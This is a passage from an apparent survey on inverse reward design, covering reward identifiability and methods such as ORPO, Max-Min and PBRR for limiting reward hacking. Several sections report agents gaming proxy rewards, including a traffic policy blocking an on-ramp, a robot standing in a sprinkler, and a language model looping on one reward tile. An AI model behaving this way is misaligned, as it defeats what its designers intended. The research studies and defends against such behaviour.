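It isn't always clear which environments the record should contain. Booth and colleagues asked participants for a reward that worked in all 12 layouts of food and water. But the layout changed at random each time a participant trained an agent, and participants tried only about four rewards on average, so most of them probably saw fewer than half the layouts. A robot that counted all 12 as the training environment would treat failures in the unseen layouts as intentional, whereas counting only the layouts the participant had trained on would leave it unsure about the rest.

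### How close does the human model have to be?

No model of a designer will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this question for rewards inferred from demonstrations and proved both a discouraging and an encouraging result.

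The discouraging result applies to any task with continuous actions. No matter how closely the robot's model is required to match the person's real behavior, some behavior within that distance leads the robot to infer a reward very far from the true one. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions the robot observed. A real person's biases are unlikely to affect those actions without also affecting nearly identical ones.

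The encouraging result rules out such cases by assuming that the probability of each action changes smoothly with the reward. As the reward for chocolate goes up, for instance, someone who has come to prefer chocolate to vanilla should not switch back. Under this assumption,

E‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(real behavior ‖ assumed behavior)]

where θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ\* is the true one, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant c measures how sharply the evidence distinguishes between rewards. Improving the human model therefore lowers the limit on the expected error.

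Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of people who were short-sighted or who overestimated their control over events. They also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing a lunar landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the robot's model of the player shifted from a near-perfect pilot toward the way these people played.

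The bound is least useful when the evidence leaves part of the reward undetermined, which is when inverse reward design needs it most. It requires c to be greater than zero, which means the evidence must give some information about every part of the reward. On a map without lava, Alice's choices are equally likely whatever the weight on lava, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the evidence identifies a unique reward. They also bound only the error in the reward's parameters, because even a small error could cause a large loss in an unknown test environment.

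Larger errors in the human model can do serious damage. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational with robots that assumed the usual noisy rationality. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person might choose a small reward nearby because they can't see a much larger one farther away. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that the distant one isn't worth much.

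People who are still learning what they want are a particular problem. Hadfield-Menell simulated people choosing among four options with unknown payoffs. The person suggested an option, the robot decided which one to take, and only the person saw the payoff. Some simulated people mostly suggested whatever had worked best so far. A robot that modeled this correctly raised their total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed they already knew the best option lowered it by 3.95. A robot with the same wrong assumption still helped simulated people who followed one of the other learning rules. Designers who work by trial and error may also be learning what they want.

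### Can the robot learn how people make mistakes?

The obvious reply is to have the robot infer the designer's biases along with the reward. But some combinations of biases and rewards are impossible to tell apart. In the designer model, the probability of a proxy depends on exp(β w·φ), and

β w·φ = (−β)(−w)·φ

A designer with weights w who tends to choose well is therefore exactly as likely to write any given proxy as one with weights −w who tends to choose badly. Rob could not tell which kind of designer Alice is from any number of proxies. He rules out the second kind by assuming that β is positive.

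Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a general version of this argument in 2018. Any behavior fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it, and they showed that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to pick out the right one. So the robot needs some assumptions about how people choose that it can't learn by watching them.

Those assumptions can be weaker than perfect or even noisy rationality. Hong and colleagues cite work by Rohin Shah and others, who tried to learn biases from demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Studies of designers can supply some of that knowledge. For example, the finding that experts score states one at a time is specific enough to build into a designer model, though none of these studies tested such a model.

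### Rewards as incomplete contracts

So far Alice has been fallible but well-meaning. Economists and lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem between people who may not mean each other well. Ideally, an employer would have a complete contract, which gives the worker the right incentive in every possible circumstance, but such contracts are usually impossible to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that reward functions fall short for many of the same reasons.

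People writing a contract or a reward can't think of everything, and covering the cases they do think of takes time and money. A court can't verify some of the things that matter, and engineers don't know how to turn some of them into a reward. The parties to a contract may also leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, just as a designer may plan to revise a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable." *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every pair of input and output.

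A good contract may even leave out something that is easy to measure. Paying teachers by test scores can lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a designer might give a self-driving car only a weak reward for speed because she has no reliable way to reward courtesy to other drivers. Rob can interpret the weak reward correctly if he knows this. If he thinks she could have rewarded courtesy, he will infer from its absence that she doesn't care about it, which is another case of a wrong choice set.

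Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill the gaps. A worker who is paid only for moving boxes will still walk around a vase that appears in the way, knowing that breaking it could mean a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. Inverse reward design gives the robot a reason to hesitate at the vase, but the robot still lacks the worker's knowledge of law and custom. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that any robust solution will have to draw on such outside norms. They don't think engineers can simply write the norms in, because the norms vary too much. For instance, the vase may not matter if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment.

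### Designers who serve someone else

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI system and its designer share a goal in principle, because the designer sets the system's goal, whereas economists assume that a hired worker has interests of their own. Inverse reward design allows for the written reward to differ from what the human wants, but it still assumes that the designer is trying to convey what the human wants. That assumption fails if the designer works for someone whose interests differ from the user's.

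Suppose Alice builds her flight-shopping assistant for a booking company. A traveler can choose between a $200 flight and a $230 flight on another airline, which pays the company a $40 commission. Alice writes a reward that makes the assistant choose the $230 flight. The assistant considers two possibilities, equally likely at first: travelers care only about price, or they would pay $50 extra to fly with the second airline. With β = 0.1 per dollar, a designer who serves travelers would write this reward 5 percent of the time in the first case and 88 percent of the time in the second. The assistant therefore becomes 95 percent sure that travelers would pay the extra $50.

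If the assistant also considers the company's profit as a possible goal, it can infer what Alice intended. But the goal it infers is the company's, so her reward provides almost no evidence of what travelers want. If the assistant starts with even odds on whether she serves the company or the traveler, its probability that travelers prefer the airline rises only from 50 to 64 percent. To learn more, it would need evidence from travelers.

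Even a designer with no such conflict has to decide whose interests count. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include the designer, the user and anyone else the system affects. For a self-driving car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* lists passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents, among others, and notes that the weight each deserves may differ by region. Inverse reward design has no rule for combining these interests. At best, it recovers the balance the designer struck. Hadfield-Menell argues that even if engineers could define "good" engagement for recommendation systems, regulators would still have to get companies to adopt the definition, and someone would have to decide who should write it.

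A company can also leave out a problem it knows about because including it would hurt the company's interests. In contract negotiations, someone who knows about a likely problem may keep quiet because raising it would weaken their position. Similarly, the booking company might know that one airline often cancels flights, and have plenty of cancellations in its test data, but give them no weight because the airline pays well. An assistant that assumes good faith would treat the zero weight as the company's considered judgment that travelers don't mind cancellations.

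## What can a written reward never reveal?

Even if the designer model is exactly right, with Alice making mistakes at the rate Rob assumes and the record of her training map accurate, Rob can't work out her true reward. She could write as many proxy rewards for that map as he wants, and several true rewards would still make all of those proxies equally likely. Her reward is partially identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data could only narrow it down to a set of candidates.

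In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) study this problem by grouping all the rewards that would produce the same data. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the robot needs the reward for. If every reward in a group leads to the same route, a robot that only has to choose a route doesn't need to know which reward is the true one.

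### What one map can settle

On Alice's original map, Rob can take route A, with four steps on dirt, or route B, with two steps on grass. Under the designer model, the probability that she writes a given proxy depends only on how much better A is than B, which is 4 × (weight on dirt) − 2 × (weight on grass). With enough proxies, Rob could estimate this difference from how often she picks the wrong one. If her true weights are (−1, −3, 0), Rob can learn from this map only that the difference is 2.

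| True weights (dirt, grass, lava) | A | B | Eight steps on dirt, or three on grass? | Cross lava (C), or take the detour (D)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3, 0) | −4 | −6 | Dirt | C |
| (−2, −5, 0) | −8 | −10 | Grass | C |
| (−1, −3, −10) | −4 | −6 | Dirt | D |

All three rewards in the table make Alice's proxies equally likely. They also all send Rob along route A, so the ambiguity does no harm on the original map. On new maps they lead to different routes, and the first two do so even without lava, on a map that has only dirt and grass.

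In general, no number of proxies for one map can separate the weights w from w′ if

(w − w′)·(φᵢ − φⱼ) = 0

for every pair of behaviors i and j that the available proxies could produce. This follows from the designer model, in which only differences in true reward matter. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same limit for demonstrations. If some combination of features has the same total whatever the person does, the person's choices reveal nothing about its value.

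Alice's mistakes can help Rob learn how much better A is. If she never made any, she would always write the proxy that leads to A, and Rob would learn only that A is better. Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for people who compare pieces of trajectories. They show that noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones, because people make more mistakes when the options are close in value. They caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. Alice will probably write only a few proxies, so Rob will learn much less than he could in theory.

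### Changes that leave behavior the same

In one approximation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the proxy as a set of demonstrations from a maximum-entropy agent. Skalse and colleagues show that even with unlimited trajectories from such an agent, an observer can't detect changes to the reward for steps the agent could never take in its environment, such as steps onto lava when the environment is a lawn.

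Another undetectable change is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. γ is the discount factor, and Φ is any function that gives each state a number (zero for states that end the task). For example, ignoring discounting, the change could subtract 5 points for stepping onto the lawn and add 5 for stepping off, so any trip that starts and ends off the lawn keeps its total. Potential shaping never changes which policies are best, even in a new environment, so Rob doesn't need to detect it.

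The third change can do serious damage when the odds of each outcome change. Suppose Rob crosses a stream on a footbridge, reaching the far bank 90 percent of the time and falling in 10 percent of the time. If reaching the bank is worth 0 and falling in is worth −10, a crossing is worth −1 on average. It would also be worth −1 if reaching the bank were worth −2 and falling in were worth +8, so no behavior on this bridge can distinguish the two rewards. On a more slippery bridge, where Rob falls in half the time, a crossing is worth −5 on average under the first reward and +3 under the second.

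Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose an action's possible results have different probabilities in the new environment than in training. Then, for any average value you choose, some reward fits the training data perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The theorem requires a reward that can depend on the state where each step ends. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this kind of ambiguity disappears, though the robot still can't learn about states it never reaches.

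### What more maps can add

Two sources of evidence have incomparable ambiguity if each can separate some rewards that the other can't. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone.

Alice's original map reveals the difference between routes A and B. The map with the lava crossing reveals the difference between C and D, which is the weight on lava minus six times the weight on dirt. If Alice's true weights are (−1, −3, −10), these differences are 2 and −4. The weights (−2, −5, −16) give the same differences, so Rob still can't tell which weights are hers. A third map, with two dirt paths of different lengths, would reveal the weight on dirt, from which Rob could work out the other two. Maps with more routes can reveal more at once, and Villin and colleagues cite proofs that as few as two sufficiently different environments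 can be enough.

A different kind of evidence from the same map often adds less. If Alice demonstrated routes on the original map instead of writing proxies, her choices would again reveal only the difference between A and B. Comparisons of short pieces of routes are an exception, because Rob could learn the weight on dirt directly by asking whether one step on dirt is worse than standing still. But even with unlimited comparisons, he would learn nothing about lava, because steps on lava are impossible on this map.

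*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates ambiguity that more environments can remove from ambiguity about the reward's scale and zero point, which they cannot. In the paper's setting, an agent collects rewards forever and always behaves optimally. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states then lead to the same behavior in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so no experiment can tell them apart and a robot doesn't need to.

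In the 2017 paper, Amin and colleagues add a known reward for each task to the person's hidden reward, which stays the same across tasks. A car might earn a known reward for parallel parking, while the hidden reward covers courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbors. If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find the hidden reward by binary search. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state whose hidden reward is zero. The agent sets a known bonus for staying, and the person's choice shows whether the hidden reward outweighs it. Each demonstration halves the range of possible hidden rewards in every state at once. If all the hidden rewards are between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find each one to within 0.01.

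The agent usually can't choose its tasks so freely. If the tasks come in an arbitrary order, and the person demonstrates the best behavior after each mistake, Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of weights and ε is the largest loss that doesn't count as a mistake. With three weights and ε = 0.1, the limit is 101 mistakes. The agent keeps a region of possible weights, acts on the weights at its center, and cuts the region down after each mistake.

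This limit doesn't guarantee that the agent ever learns the true reward. If every task is the same, the agent can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more, which works until the task changes. The theorem also assumes that the agent can survive every mistake, but if Rob drives into lava, there may be no second task.

### The prior decides what the evidence can't

People who start with different priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. But proxy rewards written for maps without lava don't change Rob's beliefs about lava, unless his prior links lava to other terrains.

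Suppose Rob knows that the penalty for dirt is 1 point a step and thinks the penalty for lava is either 0 or 10. Crossing the lava saves him six steps on dirt, so if he plans with the average reward, he crosses whenever he thinks the 10-point penalty is less than 60 percent likely. A robot that starts at 50 percent will always cross, and one that starts at 70 percent will always take the detour, however many lawns Alice designs for. Planning for the worst case doesn't remove this dependence on the prior. If every candidate reward has a lava penalty of 5 points or less, a worst-case planner crosses too.

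There is also no obviously neutral prior. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that giving equal weight to every reward within fixed limits can favor some policies over others. For example, suppose the penalties for dirt and grass are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 10. Route A is better than route B only if the grass penalty is more than twice the dirt penalty, and the probability of that is 25 percent. So this prior favors the grass by three to one before Rob reads Alice's proxy. On a map with two steps of dirt on one route and two of grass on the other, the same prior favors neither.

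Lazzati and Metelli propose priors that make each policy the expert might demonstrate equally likely, then choose the policy that does best on average over the rewards that fit the evidence. They think worst-case methods may be too conservative. They also point out that these methods need a limit on how extreme a reward can be, because without one the possible loss is infinite whatever the robot does. The choice of limit introduces its own bias.

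### When no candidate is right

A prior can also leave out the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their example is a version of Lavaland in which the robot sees each terrain as red, green and blue values and assumes the reward is linear in those three numbers.

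Suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red, and dirt is an even mix of the two. Under any linear reward, dirt is then worth exactly halfway between grass and lava. If Rob has learned from several lava-free maps that dirt is worth −1 and grass −3, he has to conclude that lava is worth +1. Risk-averse planning won't keep him off lava, because he is now sure that it is good even though he has never seen it.

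More evidence from lawns would only make Rob more confident. Evidence from a map with lava would conflict with his beliefs, but he would have no good way to respond. He could value lava at −10 and grass at −3 only by valuing dirt at −6.5. He would end up with whichever wrong reward fit the evidence best, as Mindermann and colleagues' robot did when it assumed that a nonlinear reward was linear. With 50 numbers per square, as in the original experiment, the robot could still consider candidate rewards that penalized lava.

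### How much information does a safe reward need?

A longer and more detailed proxy would leave fewer gaps. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a lower limit on the information a proxy must carry for a highly capable agent to maximize it safely. In the paper's model, the agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward r\* assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1, however the agent brings it about. The mutual information I(r\*; r̂) is the number of bits the proxy r̂ carries about r\*, and a designer who sends a fixed-length message needs at least that many bits to convey the proxy.

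The paper defines catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the reward. A humanoid robot following such a policy would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the best expected true reward from an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a reward unrelated to the true one. V̄ could be far lower than V₀, because a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward that an agent with an unrelated goal obtains.

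To reach the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

where KL measures how different two biased coins are if they come up heads with these probabilities. The number p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify many acceptable ones. If each is attainable in one environment in a thousand, it takes about a thousand.

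With V† = 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy must contain at least 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which is large but feasible. The paper's own example, an agent that maintains a company's software, requires far more information. An outcome there is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Identifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to identify millions or billions. These figures are illustrations, so the theorem by itself doesn't establish that a safe reward is impractical to specify.

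If the proxy carries too little information, a sufficiently capable agent will do catastrophically badly on average, even though random behavior would have been safe. But a further theorem shows that, under mild conditions, even a proxy with very little information can improve on V₀ if the agent stays close enough to its default policies.

The main theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is safe provides no information about a similar one. A second version allows known groups of outcomes to share a reward, but the groups must still be independent of one another. Linear rewards don't fit either version. Three weights determine the value of every route on Alice's maps, and she could convey them quite precisely in 96 bits, using 32 for each. This case, which the paper doesn't discuss, suggests that the right features could greatly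 reduce the information a designer needs to supply. The wrong features could make the true reward impossible to express, as the example with colors shows.

### Does the limit apply to an uncertain robot?

The theorem can apply even to a robot that is uncertain about the reward. Part of the proof replaces the proxy with the average true reward given the proxy, and shows that the same limit applies. The theorem therefore covers a robot that computes a posterior from the proxy alone and then maximizes the average reward, if the other assumptions hold. Taking the training map into account makes no difference if that map is unrelated to the environment where the robot will work, because the proxy and the map together are then just a longer message about the true reward. This last point is an inference from the proof, which doesn't mention training maps.

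The theorem no longer applies if the robot also treats its current environment as evidence about the reward. The theorem requires the proxy to be independent of that environment once the true reward is fixed, and a reward estimate that the robot revises when it sees the environment isn't. The paper doesn't analyze such a robot, but the robot would do at least as well as V₀ on average if its prior were correct, because it chooses the policy with the highest expected true reward given everything it knows. The best uninformed policy is always one of its options, so more information can't lower its expected reward.

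The paper's simplest example shows why the environment can be informative. In it, a random policy is more likely to reach a safe outcome than an attainable outcome picked at random is to be safe. Suppose the policy reaches a safe outcome half the time, but only one in a thousand attainable outcomes is safe. Then when undirected behavior tends to lead to an outcome, that is good evidence the outcome is safe. The intact vase in Shah and colleagues' experiments is similar evidence, because it reflects how people were already behaving. The paper limits its own theory to rewards specified in advance, and suggests that an agent could do better by learning what the designer wants from feedback, questions and its environment.

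The argument for the uncertain robot depends on a prior that correctly describes how rewards and environments are related. If the prior treats them as unrelated, the robot will ignore what it could infer from the environment, and the theorem applies again. Even with a correct prior, the guarantee covers only the average, so the robot could still cause a disaster in some environments if it did well enough in others.

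## Can the idea be used with learned rewards and large models?

Computing a posterior gets much harder outside small grids. On a grid, Rob can plan a route for each proxy reward Alice could have written, but if his policy is a neural network, he has to retrain it on each one.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Human Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill trained each policy for a traffic simulator for 8 million steps, even after shortening the training to save time. Ratner and colleagues used 1,000 sampled proxies per environment to estimate the normalizing constant. Training a traffic policy for each of 1,000 proxies would take 8 billion steps per environment. The extra term in the 2017 approximation would add another training run for each candidate true reward.

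Some shortcuts reduce this computation. One is He and Dragan's batch planning, but it needs smooth formulas for the robot's motion. The other approximation in the 2017 paper needs only one policy, trained under Alice's proxy, and treats that policy's behavior as demonstrations. A fast inverse reinforcement learning method, such as QVIRL, might then infer a posterior from them, but the tests of QVIRL used ordinary demonstrations.

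Large language models add another difficulty, because developers often train them on a learned reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to score well under the reward model. The learned reward is still a proxy, and the theory in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* covers rewards inferred from people's choices. But the 2017 designer model doesn't describe how the reward model got its weights, because nobody picked them by watching what behavior they led to. The closest equivalent to a training environment is the set of answers that people compared.

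### Staying close to known behavior

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) do not use the posterior. They argue that designers usually imagine a range of behavior and write a reward that works for it, as Alice does for lawns. In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers, and the designer wants short commutes. Average speed is a sensible proxy because, when people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes. But a policy trained to maximize average speed blocks the on-ramp so traffic already on the highway never has to slow down, and the cars on the ramp may wait indefinitely.

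Laidlaw and colleagues represent the imagined behavior with a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. They prove that

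true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's visits depart from the base policy's:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

where μ and μ₀ are the shares of time that the new policy and the base policy spend on each state and action, with later steps counting less. Suppose χ² is 1 and the proxy reward has improved by 0.8 standard deviations. If r is 0.9, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.40 standard deviations. If r is 0.5, the limit is −0.13, so the true reward may have fallen.

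This suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty grows quickly for behavior that is rare under the base policy. Suppose a map has two kinds of squares, and the new policy divides its time equally between them. If the base policy spends 10 percent of its time on one kind, χ² is about 1.8. If it spends 1 percent there, χ² is about 24, and if it never goes there, χ² is infinite. So Rob will avoid anything the base policy never reaches, whether it is lava or a pot of gold, whatever its weight in the proxy.

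The base policy replaces the record of Alice's training environment, but it provides different information. If every route on her map crosses one step of lava, inverse reward design leaves Rob unsure about lava. The base policy would cross that step too, so the χ² penalty would treat lava as familiar. The base policy also has to operate in the environment where Rob will work, whereas the 2017 method needs only a record of where Alice tested.

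Developers already use a penalty of this general kind in RLHF, usually on changes in the probabilities of a model's responses, measured by KL divergence. That works for single answers, but small changes in action can add up over a long task. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the states a policy reaches can prevent this.

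The resulting algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), trains a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and uses its output to estimate χ². ORPO alternates between training this network and the policy, so it doesn't have to train a separate policy for every possible proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five environments. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy gave the cost of treatment priority over the patient's health. In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political damage lockdowns cause. In a small grid, all the tomatoes looked watered when the robot stood in a sprinkler. For RLHF, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

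| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

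Without a penalty, the policies did much worse than the base policy. The χ² penalty closed more than 80 percent of the gap between the base policy and the policy trained on the true reward in traffic and diabetes, but only 11 percent in the pandemic. For each penalty, the researchers reported results at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a real designer couldn't measure.

Language models can also exploit a proxy reward without further training. A developer might have a model write several answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that reward hacking is inevitable when such methods rely on an imperfect reward. It introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that calibrates these methods to limit the harm. Like inverse reward design, HedgeTune guards against relying too heavily on the proxy, but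 it doesn't try to infer what the designer meant.

### Training against every correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the base policy and the correlation but bring back a set of candidate rewards, which contains every reward that has correlation r with the proxy across the states and actions the base policy visits. Their Max-Min algorithm looks for the policy whose lowest score across the set is highest. The 2017 robot applied the same rule to samples from its posterior.

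The set is infinite, but the worst reward for a given policy has an exact formula. After rescaling, each reward in the set is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, that uncorrelated part is as bad for the policy as it can be:

worst-case gain = r p − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − p²)

where p is the gain in proxy reward. With a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, as before, the worst-case gain is 0.46 if r is 0.9 and −0.12 if r is 0.5. These limits are slightly better than the ones from Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem.

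Since the set has no probabilities, a bizarre reward counts as much as a sensible one. A second version, Linear Max-Min, limits the set to rewards that are linear in known features and have no negative weights, which brings it closer to inverse reward design. The weights of the worst-case reward show the designer which features the policy is most vulnerable on.

Liu and colleagues tested Max-Min in the same five environments, and its worst case was better than ORPO's in all of them. In the diabetes simulator, for example, the worst case was −1.7 standard deviations, compared with −27.5 for ORPO. But even the Max-Min policies were not guaranteed to match the base policy, which by definition scores zero under every reward in the set.

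Only Linear Max-Min had a positive worst case across linear rewards built from the proxy's own features, scoring 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. Those figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the researchers used the features of the true reward, which in the pandemic include political cost. The protection depends on having the right features, as it does in inverse reward design.

Under the true reward, ORPO did better than Max-Min in traffic, RLHF and the tomato grid, and worse in the other two. The comparison gave ORPO an advantage because its settings came from a search that used the true reward. Liu and colleagues chose r using the worst-case score, which doesn't require knowing the true reward.

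A bad choice of r can produce a policy much worse than the base policy. In the tomato grid, an r of 0.7 reduced the true reward to 0.16, compared with 5.96 for the base policy. In traffic, the researchers tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced policies better than the base policy. Too high an r makes training rely too much on the proxy. A low r should be safe in theory, because copying the base policy guarantees a gain of zero. The poor results at low values therefore suggest that training failed to find the best policy, perhaps because the second network gave inaccurate estimates of how often the policies visited rare states.

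Liu and colleagues suggest estimating r from a sample of states and actions whose true rewards are known. Someone would have to supply those rewards, so the method may need the designer's help after all.

### Repairing the proxy with preferences

ORPO and Max-Min leave the proxy as it is and rely on the base policy to limit the damage, so a poor base policy can hold them back. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues correct the proxy itself. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), treats the true reward as the proxy plus a correction, and trains a neural network to supply the correction for each step. In each round, it

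1. trains a policy on the current reward,
2. runs that policy and a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations,
3. shows a person pairs of trajectories, one from each policy, and asks which is better, and
4. updates the correction to fit all the answers so far.

Suppose Alice's proxy sends Rob along route C, across the lava, while the reference policy takes the detour, D. Under the proxy, C scores −2 and D scores −8, but Alice prefers D. The correction could fit her preference by adding more than 6 points to D or by subtracting more than 6 from C. Adding points to D might teach Rob to drive on dirt for its own sake.

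PBRR favors subtracting from C because it assumes that the reward a designer gives a step is usually either right or too high. It also discourages corrections to trajectories that the proxy already ranks correctly. Both effects weaken over time, so the person's answers can eventually override them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in the traffic, pandemic and diabetes simulators and a harder version of the tomato grid. They compared it with methods that learned a reward from preferences alone, methods that corrected the proxy in other ways, and a method that optimized the original proxy with a penalty like ORPO's. By the end of the tests, PBRR matched or outperformed all of them in every environment. Over nine runs, it was significantly better than each method that learned from preferences at some point in every environment except traffic. None of them was significantly better than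 PBRR once the questions had begun.

In the tomato grid, trajectories that visited more tomatoes always won the comparisons. After 1,800 answers, a method that learned from preferences alone had learned to reward simply being on a tomato square, so its policy stayed on one square and left the other tomatoes dry. PBRR started from a proxy that already rewarded watering, so it mainly had to correct the reward for the sprinkler.

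The optimism assumption helped but wasn't essential. When the researchers changed the proxy to penalize visits to three of the nine tomatoes, PBRR still came close to the best possible result, though it needed more answers. It also took only one round to repair a traffic proxy that had no reward for speed. PBRR failed when the researchers replaced the tomato grid's proxy with a randomly initialized neural network, which contained no information about the task. They recommend learning a reward from scratch in such cases.

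Even a randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well as the usual one, because a reference policy only has to provide a useful contrast. The researchers prove that, under idealized assumptions including noiseless answers, once the trained policy stops changing, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. But a repaired reward can still have flaws. In the diabetes simulator, policies eventually got worse when they trained on the repaired reward for much longer than PBRR had.

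PBRR requires training at least one new policy per round, far fewer than the thousands of training runs a posterior might take. But each round also requires many comparisons: 361 in traffic and the tomato grid, 1,521 in diabetes and 6,241 in the pandemic. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the answers. In the tomato grid, performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise in those answers, which would reduce a 90 percent chance of a correct answer to 75 percent.

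Like inverse reward design, PBRR treats the written reward as useful but fallible. But it produces a single corrected reward without estimating its uncertainty, and it does not record where the designer tested the proxy. Such a record would be misleading in these benchmarks, because each proxy leads to bad behavior in its own environment. If the tomato grid were the training environment, inverse reward design would treat standing in the sprinkler as evidence of what the designer wanted. PBRR can correct that error, but only after a policy has made it and someone has objected, so it is safest to use in simulation.

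### Can language models work out what the designer meant?

A language model's training text includes a great deal about lava, so the model could supply prior knowledge that Alice's lawns can't. Merker and colleagues have already used a language model to judge which features were irrelevant to a task. But to interpret a written reward as inverse reward design does, the model would also have to take into account where the designer tested that reward.

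A direct test might give a model Alice's reward and one of two training maps, then ask whether she minds lava. Only one of the maps would have a short cut across lava. If the model is given that map, it should be much more confident that she doesn't mind lava. There may be no published test of this kind yet.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, studied the related question of whether language models pursue a goal that nobody has stated. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds into text and tested four models on them. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions, but not the goal or the reward function. The researchers recorded both the observed reward, which is the proxy, and a hidden reward for what the designer wanted.

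In one grid, a boat earns reward for stepping onto arrow tiles, but the designer wants it to complete laps of a circuit. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile, and its average hidden score was 12.7. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out the goal for itself, completed laps and scored 48.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.1 with no stated goal and 22.0 when the researchers told it to complete laps, which was still less than half of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score.

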